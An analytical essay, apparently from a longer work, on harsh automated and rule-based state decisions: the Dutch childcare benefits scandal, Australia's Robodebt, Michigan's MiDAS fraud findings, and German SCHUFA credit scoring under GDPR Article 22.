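Real debts could be much larger than the one in the example. *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article from the partisan news site De Dagelijkse Standaard that should be read with some caution, describes a Hague court's ruling of 25 November 2026 about one family. Over eight benefit years, the service reclaimed, withheld or offset more than €200,000 from the mother, some of it rightly. In 2017 the tax office began taking part of her wages, leaving her €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. It did not stop until 2022. She eventually received €197,092 in compensation. The court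 held that the state was also liable for harm to her three children, but it considered the case exceptional.

### The choices people made

The Council of State advises on new laws, and a separate division of it is the highest court for disputes over benefits. In 2004, its advisers recommended a hardship clause for unforeseen or distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that a service paying so many benefits had to work like a machine and that exceptions would disrupt it. Members of parliament considered adding the clause anyway, but passed the law without one.

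The law did not require the all-or-nothing approach, however, and the committee found no sign that legislators had intended it. In 2009, the service asked the government's lawyer whether it could set the benefit to zero when parents had not paid their contribution. He replied that it could set a lower benefit, that it had to assess each case individually and that it could make a proportional award. He called the strict reading only arguable. The service chose that reading anyway, because it regarded these parents as fraudsters, and then sought the courts' approval.

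The Council of State's judges upheld the strict reading. The service took this as permission to continue, extended the approach to administrative errors, and won again. As the rulings accumulated, officials who wanted a softer approach had almost no legal discretion left. A judge who followed Aristotle's account of equity would have asked whether legislators meant a family to lose €10,800 because of €300. The judges did not do so until 23 October 2019, when they abandoned the all-or-nothing approach.

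Several people in government had doubts long before then. Weekers at first wanted parents in one fraud case to pay only their missing contributions. He gave way after a Council of State ruling in December 2012, when his officials told him the law left no alternative. In August 2013, officials at the social affairs ministry wrote that full recovery felt like a very severe punishment for parents who had not known the rules. In late 2014, tax officials proposed to collect only the missing contribution. Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers, supported this and was willing to raise it with the social affairs minister if their officials could not agree. Social affairs officials did not want the change, Wiebes forgot about it, and nobody reminded him.

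Appealing did little to help parents. The service handled objections slowly, and the people who dealt with them were not independent of those who had made the decisions. In March 2017, one of the service's senior specialists described its mistakes in a memo and argued for compensation, but nobody told Wiebes.

### What the inquiries concluded

The Tweede Kamer's committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the legislature for a very strict law that left too little room for individual circumstances, the finance ministry for running the benefit as a mass process, and the administrative courts for helping the harsh practice continue for years.

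A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy across the government, published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law") on 26 February 2024. According to a question from the MP Stultiens in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2024), the inquiry concluded that another benefits scandal could happen tomorrow. In its first response, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2024), the cabinet did not dispute the criticism. It recalled that an earlier cabinet had called the affair a black page in the history of Dutch government, and said the new report prompted the same recognition.

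Amnesty International's press summary gave the algorithm a larger role, stating that racial profiling was part of the system's design and that tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused "as a result". Amnesty's FAQ, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), more cautiously describes the model as a small but important and neglected part of the scandal. The FAQ's description fits the evidence better, because officials were stopping benefits for whole groups of parents before the service expanded its automated checks in 2013.

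The 2020 committee is not a neutral judge of the model's importance either. Parliament had left blacklists and risk profiles based on nationality out of the committee's remit, so the committee had little reason to weigh their role against that of the harsh rules.

The documentary record may also be incomplete. In spring 2026, the government told parliament that it had rediscovered a "data vault" holding tens of millions of documents about the scandal, some possibly relevant to both inquiries (Welingelichte Kringen, *Eerenberg wil nog geen aangifte tegen ambtenaren om datakluis*). Ministers announced a first release of documents about the vault that December in a letter to parliament (1848.nl, *Openbaarmaking van documenten over de datakluis*, 2026). The vault could change what we know about who was aware of the harm, but probably not what we know about how the rules affected families.

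### Machine or merciless rule?

The harm in the scandal may have come from a machine without mercy, or from merciless laws and officials, with the model selecting the victims. One way to test these explanations is to separately change how parents were selected and what rule was applied to them.

Suppose there are 1,000 families with Dutch citizenship and 1,000 without, and 100 families in each group have made the same €300 mistake as the family above. Using a biased model, officials check 5 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. On average, they find 5 mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second.

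| Selection | Rule | Families who owe money | Total owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | All-or-nothing | 25, of whom 20 lack citizenship | €270,000 |
| Neutral | All-or-nothing | 25, split about equally | €270,000 |
| Biased | Proportional | 25, of whom 20 lack citizenship | €6,750 |

Making the selection neutral spreads the harm more fairly but doesn't reduce the total. Changing the rule removes almost all of the debt, though families without Dutch citizenship still bear four fifths of what remains. Using the model would still have been wrong if the rule had been repaired, because discrimination is wrong even when the sums are small.

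The second reading therefore explains the ruinous debts much better. It also fits how the service worked, since officials checked the selected applications and decided what to reclaim, whereas software calculated the debts in Australia's Robodebt scheme. But it overstates the model's role in choosing the victims. Fraud investigators chose the CAF 11 parents because of the childcare provider those parents used.

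The first reading is also right that the model and the newer computer system let the service check far more applications, and a harsh rule does more damage when officials can apply it to more people. The cabinet also refused a hardship clause because it wanted the service to run like a machine. Pope Leo's argument that harm can lie in a system's design applies well to that decision, even though the system was mostly made up of people.

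The scandal suggests that having a human decide is not enough to make room for mercy. Officials handled the files, and some of their superiors felt sorry for the parents, but that sympathy had no effect for years. The people who felt it either lacked the power to change the rule or did not persistently use what power they had.

### Repairing the harm

By October 2026, about 70,000 people had come forward as possible victims and the government had recognized 44,000 parents, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Each recognized parent gets at least €30,000. The government said in answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, that after a full assessment about 60 percent had received exactly this minimum and 40 percent had received more. The average was about €40,400, which implies an average of about €56,000 for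 parents who got more than the minimum. These payments came to just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. The budget for the whole repair operation is approaching €12 billion, though not all of it has been spent.

The government has finished nearly all the full assessments, but many parents also claim for further damage, and those claims are moving slowly. A foundation that handles them completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675 for everyone entitled to extra compensation to receive an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Thousands of objections are also waiting. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge, was one of the officials who warned early about the treatment of parents. She still aims to finish by the end of 2027, but Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde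 Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reports that the government is likely to miss that target.

The €30,000 minimum is a generous amount set by rule. It spares parents from proving every euro of harm, but it can exceed what some of them lost, and the same official answers include a question about how often this happened. Individual assessment fits each family's losses more closely but takes much longer. In January 2025, an advisory committee recommended two simpler routes for compensating further damage, with generous standard amounts, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2026). The government adopted the advice and kept individual calculation for complicated cases.

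### Room for hardship since 2019

The most important change was the proportional rule, which gives our family most of the relief a hardship clause would have given, without anyone having to ask for it. Parliament has since added a general hardship clause to the benefits law.

Officials still sometimes set a benefit to zero. For 2020, they did so in 4,500 cases because they could not establish that the family had used any childcare, according to official answers on 1848.nl. This is reasonable if the family used none. But a parent who used childcare and lost the paperwork faces much the same result as before, and needs an official who will accept other evidence.

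The repair operation has some flexibility on deadlines. Between 1 April and 1 June 2026, 286 parents claimed for further damage after the deadline. Officials must weigh the interests involved before rejecting a late claim, according to a government letter on Officiële Bekendmakingen, and general administrative law excuses lateness when there is a good reason.

The argument about sand in the gears persists because the service is still enormous. It expects to pay about €22 billion through 8.3 million benefits in 2026, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). If one benefit in 1,000 called for an exception, officials would have 8,300 cases to consider. At four hours each, that is about 33,000 hours of work, or roughly 20 full-time staff. That cost seems bearable. Finding the cases is harder, because many parents who lost their benefit had already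 struggled with the forms and might not ask for an exception.

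## Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials at least looked at the applications that the model selected. Australia and Michigan removed that step. Under the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, Australia demanded that people repay welfare benefits because of a calculation that nobody had checked against their payslips. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud, often before any staff member had seen the case. In both places, the software lacked facts that a caseworker could have found by asking.

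### What Australian caseworkers used to do

Australians on income support had to tell the government what they earned each fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depended on the answer. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker, usually as one sum for a period of up to a year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had been comparing the two records for years.

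A mismatch did not prove that someone had been overpaid, let alone dishonest. Each year the department picked about 20,000 files with large discrepancies. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. This account comes from the overview by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, reproduced in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

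According to an internal email from November 2014 in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department had mismatches for 260,000 people in a single financial year but only enough staff for about 30,000 reviews. Officials wanted to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three earlier years. At 30,000 a year, that would have taken 29 years, so they proposed to calculate the debts automatically, without asking employers. The government expected the budget package that included this plan to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the new debts.

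Because the department was short of staff, it had left most of the smaller discrepancies alone, which amounted to a rough leniency. It had probably lost little by doing so. The Royal Commission thought that the roughly 20,000 files reviewed each year had already yielded most of the money.

### How averaging created debts

Robodebt relied on income averaging. The software took the pay an employer had reported, divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period, and compared each share with what the person had declared. If the share was high enough to reduce the benefit for that fortnight, the department counted an overpayment.

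Suppose a benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by half of any earnings above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13, when she draws the full benefit. She reports everything correctly and owes nothing. Her income for the year is $26,000, which the software averages to $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit should have fallen by half of $900, or $450. The software therefore calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights, a debt of $5,850.

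Two other people with the same yearly income and the same total benefit would get the same bill:

| What the person did | True debt | Debt under averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earned $2,000 in 13 fortnights and claimed in the other 13 | $0 | $5,850 |
| Earned $2,000 in 13 fortnights and claimed in those same 13, hiding the earnings | $6,500 | $5,850 |
| Earned $1,000 in all 26 fortnights and claimed in 13 of them, hiding the earnings | $5,850 | $5,850 |

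Earnings of $2,000 reduce the benefit to zero, so the second person was entitled to nothing, and averaging understates his debt by $650. Only the third bill is right, because only that person earned the same amount every fortnight. Many people on income support have irregular work, which is often why they need the support. The law required each fortnight to be assessed separately so that people would get help when they had no money coming in.

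Officials had some warning that averaging made debts larger. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, an internal document from December 2014 recorded an increase of about 13 percent.

Caseworkers had used averaging before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient agreed that it matched what they had really earned. The method also did not need a computer. In 2015, the department ran a manual version of Robodebt in which staff relied on the tax office's figures if the recipient did not respond. An official who followed this procedure would have billed the woman in the example for the same $5,850. To protect her, the instructions had to tell the official to find out when she had worked.

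### The burden of proof

When a government claims that someone owes it money, it normally has to show that the debt exists. Robodebt reversed this burden of proof. In November 2014, an official in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, told colleagues that the plan would skip the detailed investigation of fortnightly income and "place the onus on the individual customer to either accept or challenge the debt".

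Challenging it could be very hard. The scheme initially went back about five years, but the Department of Human Services' website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The department deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people towards a website that sometimes deleted income they had already declared or counted the same earnings twice.

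Many people never saw a letter, because the department had sent it to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people contacted the department. Others confirmed online that the yearly total was correct, as it often was, but the department didn't warn them that it would then average that total. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online process.

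The department could also add a 10 percent penalty. The woman in the example would then owe $6,435, including $585 for failing to report a change in income that she had in fact reported.

The department had the legal power to ask employers for information, so averaging was not the last resort that officials claimed it was. Officials also argued that people had been given a chance to provide better information, but those who didn't reply had often moved house, so their silence was not good evidence of a debt.

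If people did not pay, the department could take money from their current benefits or tax refunds, or call in debt collectors. Felicity de Somerville, a mother from Melbourne, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (2026).

### What officials knew

The Department of Social Services received two internal warnings before the scheme began. On 7 November 2014, a policy adviser wrote that averaging was inconsistent with the law, that the debts could be wrong and that he could not see how the government would defend them in court. On 18 December, a department lawyer advised in a single sentence that such debts might not be consistent with the legislation. One official who went to early meetings about the plan later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that it had seemed laughable,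 and another recalled wanting to swear. Neither shared these reactions with the department proposing the plan.

In February 2015, a memo told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, the social services minister and a future prime minister, agreed that officials should develop it and work on the necessary changes. By early March, the version prepared for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the plan on 25 March.

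The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017. The Department of Social Services gave his office a new legal opinion in favor of averaging, and dismissed the 2014 advice with an explanation that the Royal Commission later found untrue. The Ombudsman's report criticized the letters for not explaining averaging but found that the system could calculate debts correctly, according to The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017). This was true if people supplied their pay for every fortnight. Ministers nevertheless cited the report for years as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

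Some members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The Department of Human Services corrected those cases but went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so few outsiders noticed. An appeal could help only the person who brought it, not those too ill, frightened or confused to appeal.

In August 2018, a law firm drafted advice that the practice was not permissible, and nobody asked for a final version. The government changed the practice only after two recipients sued in the Federal Court. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, said that averages could not establish a debt unless other evidence showed a steady income. The government announced in November that it would stop relying on averages alone.

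In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and said the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it in early 2017. At that time, newspapers were full of stories about people who had been wrongly accused, and had reported a young man's suicide. The government instead attacked its critics in the media.

The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It considered both cases serious corrupt conduct but did not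 refer either person for prosecution, partly because a criminal court could not hear some of their key admissions. It cleared the other four, including Morrison. Morrison said in his 2026 *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the findings cleared him of misleading Cabinet and supported his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. Caseworkers had used averaging before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances.

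### Compensation and new rules

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It also agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024 because the first settlement had not taken account of what the Royal Commission uncovered. On 23 June 2026, the court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average payment would be about A$3,800. Claimants can choose a fixed payment, due by March 2027, or an individual assessment, for which payments are not expected to start until mid-2028. Dutch parents have also had to choose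 between a faster payment and a more precise one.

The Royal Commission wanted a consistent legal framework for automation in government, with a clear way to seek a review and published rules that independent experts could check. Australia still had no such framework in November 2026, although an independent member of parliament had introduced a bill that September. The Centre for Public Integrity, a research organization, warned that month that the government risked repeating Robodebt. It cited a tool that determines how much home care older people receive. According to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report, the tool often underestimates their needs, and the assessors who use it are not allowed to correct the result. If that is right, the assessors no longer have the authority they need to protect people from the tool's errors.

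### How MiDAS turned mismatches into fraud

Under Robodebt, the Australian government mostly accused people of owing money, while Michigan also accused claimants of lying. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, short for Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The system searched for discrepancies in records, determined whether claimants had committed fraud and started to collect the money, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

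One source of discrepancies was similar to Robodebt's. Employers reported wages quarterly, but people claimed benefits weekly, and the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly across its weeks. Suppose a man earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. His wages average about $462 a week over the quarter, so he appears to have been working while he claimed benefits.

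MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which included a question about whether the person had intentionally given false information to get benefits. The court in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst.*, a lawsuit by people the system had accused, explained that the questionnaire did not include the agency's reasons for suspecting them. MiDAS automatically made a finding of fraud if the claimant gave certain answers or failed to reply within ten days. The agency posted the questions to claimants' online accounts, but many of these were dormant because it was reviewing claims from the previous six years, and some people never received a questionnaire.

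A fraud finding could bring a demand for repayment, a penalty and possible prosecution. The state could seize tax refunds and take part of people's wages. Theresa Martin, who had claimed benefits in 2013 while underemployed, told Northern Express she learned about her case from a bill for almost $9,000. She was later exonerated.

Fraud requires intent, which a discrepancy cannot establish. A person may have misread a form, reported pay in the wrong week or believed their employer had reported it. A caseworker could have telephoned to ask for an explanation, though they might have misjudged the answer.

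The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015. In 2017, it announced that a legal agreement had formalized the change (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*). In *Cahoo*, state officials argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no injuries and that the officials had not caused any. A later settlement provided $20 million for people the system had wrongly accused, and gave them more than the full amount the agency had falsely claimed from them, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

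### Were the human decisions better?

In 2016, the agency reviewed 22,427 cases in which MiDAS had found fraud without human involvement. It found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The resulting 93 percent error rate is the best-known figure about MiDAS, but it covers only these automated decisions, not all of the agency's fraud findings in that period.

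*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports the unemployment agency's final figures, from a larger review that it completed in August 2017. The agency reversed 85 percent of 40,195 computer-only findings and 44 percent of 22,589 findings in cases that the computer had flagged and then referred to an investigator. The review covered only people who had not appealed. If the larger group included the 2016 cases, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the remaining computer-only findings, which would explain the fall in the rate from 93 to 85 percent.

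It is tempting to conclude that investigators cut the error rate in half. But the agency did not assign cases to them at random, and it reviewed only cases that had ended in a penalty. Anyone an investigator had already cleared was left out. The invented figures below show two very different ways to arrive at 44 percent:

| Who decides | People flagged | Guilty of fraud | Found guilty | Wrongly found guilty | Error rate |
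|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 1,000 | 150 | 1,000 | 850 | 85% |
| Careful investigators, similar cases | 1,000 | 150 | 268 | 118 | 44% |
| Investigators who approve every accusation, stronger cases | 1,000 | 560 | 1,000 | 440 | 44% |

The careful investigators save 732 innocent people from an accusation, far more than the fall in the error rate suggests. The investigators in the last row save nobody, and look better than the computer only because they received more cases of real fraud.

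We cannot tell from Michigan's figures which of these is closer to the truth, but they do show that a person's involvement was a weak safeguard. Interim results from May 2017 show that the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement and reversed 47.5 percent of them. In 72 percent of those reversals, the original finding had relied on averaging wages over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Some staff may have trusted the computer too readily, a tendency called automation bias. But even an attentive investigator would have gone wrong by accepting quarterly averages as proof. Employers often would not supply weekly figures, so a human decision-maker also had to be persistent to get the facts.

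People could still owe money after the agency reversed a fraud finding against them. The agency reports that most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The error rates are therefore a much better measure of wrongful fraud accusations than of wrongful demands for repayment.

### A correct but unforgiving system

If employers had reported pay for each fortnight, software could have calculated every Australian debt correctly without a caseworker. The woman in the first example would have received no bill. The law as written already suited her case, so she did not need mercy, or even equity in Aristotle's sense. The Dutch parents were in a different position for years because Dutch courts had upheld the harsh rule.

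The other two people in the table would still have owed $6,500 and $5,850. Suppose the third had failed to declare her earnings only because she misunderstood the form. Under a correct system, she would still have to repay all $5,850, perhaps five years after she had spent it. If she could afford $50 a fortnight, this would take four and a half years. The Royal Commission doubted that many of the real debts were large enough to justify interrupting people's lives so long afterwards, and some may have cost more to collect than they were worth.

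The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that staff consider each person's circumstances before collecting a debt and respond proportionately to hardship. It also recommended that the government restore a six-year limit on suing for welfare debts. Parliament had removed this limit in 2016. A time limit is a form of leniency that software can apply, but this one would probably have spared few people in Robodebt's early years, when most of the debts were less than six years old.

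In Michigan, a correct system would have dropped the fraud penalties for people who had made honest mistakes, but still asked them to repay what they had been overpaid. Many had claimed benefits because they had lost a job, and some would have struggled to repay the money. Forgiving part of the debt would have been merciful, but the unemployment fund would have lost that money, so someone with authority over the fund would have had to decide when to allow it.

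## SCHUFA: credit scores and the memory of old debts

Software can apply a time limit to an old debt without anyone deciding who deserves leniency. Courts have argued for years about how long SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, may keep records of unpaid debts, and whether a person must be involved when one of its scores leads to a refusal.

SCHUFA is a private company that tells banks and other clients how creditworthy people are. It gets some of its information from creditors, who report unpaid bills, and some from public registers, such as the register of insolvencies. It uses a person's characteristics to calculate a score, such as the probability that they will repay a loan.

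A bank can obtain a loan applicant's credit score before deciding whether to lend. If the score is too low, the bank almost always refuses, according to a German court's findings reported in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union.

That case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. SafeRent had given much the same answer about Mary Louis's apartment.

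### The rule in Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introductory text gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human involvement.

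There are three exceptions. An institution may make a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, stricter conditions apply to the use of sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

An institution that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, and the CJEU has held that these include the same three rights. The court also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an institution can break the rule even if nobody complains.

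Article 22 does not specify how the person who intervenes should decide. In the earlier loan example, the officer could hear the 40 applicants whose score was right, apply the bank's rule correctly and refuse them all. Pope Francis objected that algorithms must not exclude compassion. Human intervention under Article 22 makes compassion possible, but only if the bank has authorized someone to act on it.

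### Who made the decision about OQ?

Article 22 applies only to decisions that are solely automated and have a legal or similarly significant effect. SCHUFA argued that it made no decision because it merely prepared information and the bank decided, so Article 22 did not apply to it.

The CJEU rejected this argument in December 2023. It reasoned that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The score also affected OQ significantly, because a bank that receives a low score nearly always refuses to lend. The court concluded that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

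The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not use the rules on automated decisions to demand an explanation from SCHUFA. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Each company could then send her to the other. The critics' fourth complaint is that nobody takes responsibility, and the ruling partly answers it by making the company that calculates the score responsible for it.

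SCHUFA could continue scoring people, but only under one of the three exceptions. The German court that referred the case thought only one provision of German data protection law could authorize the scoring, and it seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with EU law. The Court of Justice left that question to the German court. It interprets EU law and does not settle the dispute itself, according to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (CJEU, 2023).

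The ruling has two weaknesses for someone in OQ's position. A person at SCHUFA could correct her score but could not lend her money. The ruling also depends on how strongly the bank draws on the score. A bank whose staff seriously weigh other evidence may no longer be drawing strongly on it, but a bank whose staff only appear to weigh other evidence might claim the same. A later section discusses how to tell real review from a formality.

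### What the company must explain

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company went to court, claiming a trade secret. The court ruled against it in October 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK had to sue again.

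By then there were signs that what the company had told her was untrue. The information it gave her, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, but according to the assessment the phone operator used, she could not afford €10 a month. The company had said only that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse the company from explaining it. If the real assessment differed from the one CK had received, the company also had to explain the difference.

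The court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose an applicant scores 52 and needs 60. The company might tell her that she would have scored 61 with one fewer missed payment, or 57 with an extra €300 of monthly income. She then knows that the missed payment matters more and can check whether she missed it.

Such an explanation can also show that behaving differently would not raise a person's score. A court-appointed expert listed date of birth, address and sex among the data that might have been used in CK's assessment. If only being ten years older would have raised her score, she could not improve it by behaving better. Francis objected to judging people by their past behaviour, but a score that depends on age and address may leave them even less hope.

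Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they cannot decide alone what to withhold. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The CJEU held that Austria could not apply a general rule denying people access whenever that access would reveal a trade secret.

Although an explanation does not oblige anyone to change the result, it makes a hearing more useful because people can hardly argue that they are exceptions to a rule they do not know.

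### New rules in the EU and Britain

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive addresses the problem that a person at SCHUFA cannot approve a loan. National laws implementing it must apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant may ask the lender for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation, a chance to express a point of view, and a review of the assessment and the decision.

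The right covers more cases than Article 22 because it applies even when the assessment is only partly automated. A bank therefore cannot avoid it by asking an employee to approve each refusal. The right also applies to the lender, which can approve the credit. The right would probably not have helped CK, since an ordinary phone contract is not a loan, and it does not cover people looking for an apartment.

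The directive leaves little room for mercy, because a lender may grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. A reviewer who learns that an applicant has recovered from an illness can correct the assessment and approve the loan, but may not approve a loan out of sympathy for someone who is unlikely to repay. Lenders have this duty because it protects borrowers from debts they cannot manage.

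In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The new wording would say when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would remain, but the Commission wants to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, a customer can argue that a bank with loan officers does not need to automate its refusals. That argument would fail under the proposal, although the customer could still ask for human intervention afterwards.

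Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The act generally permits significant automated decisions if the institution tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data. The act counts a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it.

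A prohibition requires the institution to justify automation before it refuses anyone, while the British rule leaves most of the work to the people refused. That favors confident people with time to spare. The Australians who never answered a Robodebt letter would probably not have asked for a human review either.

### Six months or three years

Another dispute concerned two people, UF and AB, who had gone through insolvency. German courts released them from their remaining debts in December 2020 and March 2021. The public insolvency register showed these decisions for six months, but SCHUFA copied them into its own database and kept them for three years. A code of conduct drawn up by the credit bureaus and approved by a data protection authority allowed this. UF and AB asked SCHUFA to delete the entries. SCHUFA refused, and the data protection authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA.

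In *SCHUFA Holding (Discharge from remaining debts)* (2023), the CJEU applied a general test from the GDPR. If a company relies on a legitimate interest to process someone's data, the interest must be real, the company must need the data to pursue it, and the person's own interests must not outweigh it. The court accepted that lenders have a legitimate interest in knowing whether customers can pay, and noted that EU law requires them to check. Reliable information also reduces fraud.

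The court weighed this against the harm to someone who has just been through insolvency. Lenders treat a discharge as a bad sign, so the entry can make it much harder for a person to meet basic needs. German legislators had decided that the public's interest in the information lasted six months. A discharge is meant to let a person "re-enter economic life", and SCHUFA would defeat that purpose by keeping the record after it was deleted from the register. The court therefore held that keeping the record for more than six months was unlawful, even if the code of conduct allowed it, and that SCHUFA had to delete it.

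The CJEU left the German court to decide whether SCHUFA could keep its own copy during the six months. Even if it could, people would have the right to object on grounds relating to their own situation, and SCHUFA would then have to show compelling reasons to keep the data.

Legislators had already decided how long a discharge should count against someone, and the court stopped a private company from extending that period. Nobody had to find that UF and AB deserved a second chance or had become better at managing money. The rule also protects people who would never think of writing to SCHUFA. It would have helped someone like Kim Fuller, the Maryland state employee whose bankruptcy still counted against her eight years later.

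### People who paid late

Many more people fall behind on a bill and eventually pay it. Germany's public register of debtors deletes an entry once the person has paid. The higher regional court in Cologne concluded that SCHUFA must do the same, and awarded €500 to a plaintiff whose entries SCHUFA had kept. The plaintiff had three debts from 2019 to 2021 and had paid them up to 21 months late, according to *Credit data storage*, a report by the German technology news site heise. SCHUFA continued to tell companies that the plaintiff's risk of default was "very critical".

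In December 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned that ruling. SCHUFA had learned about these debts from the creditors, not from a public register, so it was not keeping public register data for longer than the register did. The court accepted standard storage periods as long as they left enough room for individual circumstances, and it generally approved of the periods in the credit bureaus' newer code of conduct. It sent the case back to Cologne to examine whether the plaintiff had shown any special circumstances.

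The periods now differ widely, and in the United States they are much longer:

| What the record shows | How long a credit bureau may keep it |
|---|---|
| Discharge after insolvency, Germany | As long as the public register does, which is six months |
| One late debt, payment reported within 100 days, no other entries in the public registers, Germany | 18 months |
| Other debts that the person has since paid, Germany | Three years |
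| Bankruptcy with a repayment plan, United States | Seven years in practice |
| Other personal bankruptcy, United States | Ten years |

Oddly, the German retention periods allow SCHUFA to keep the record of a repaid debt six times as long as the record of a discharge after insolvency. Suppose that two people each fall behind on €5,000, and in June 2025 one receives a discharge and the other pays in full. SCHUFA must delete the record of the discharge by the end of 2025, but it may keep the record of the paid debt until June 2028.

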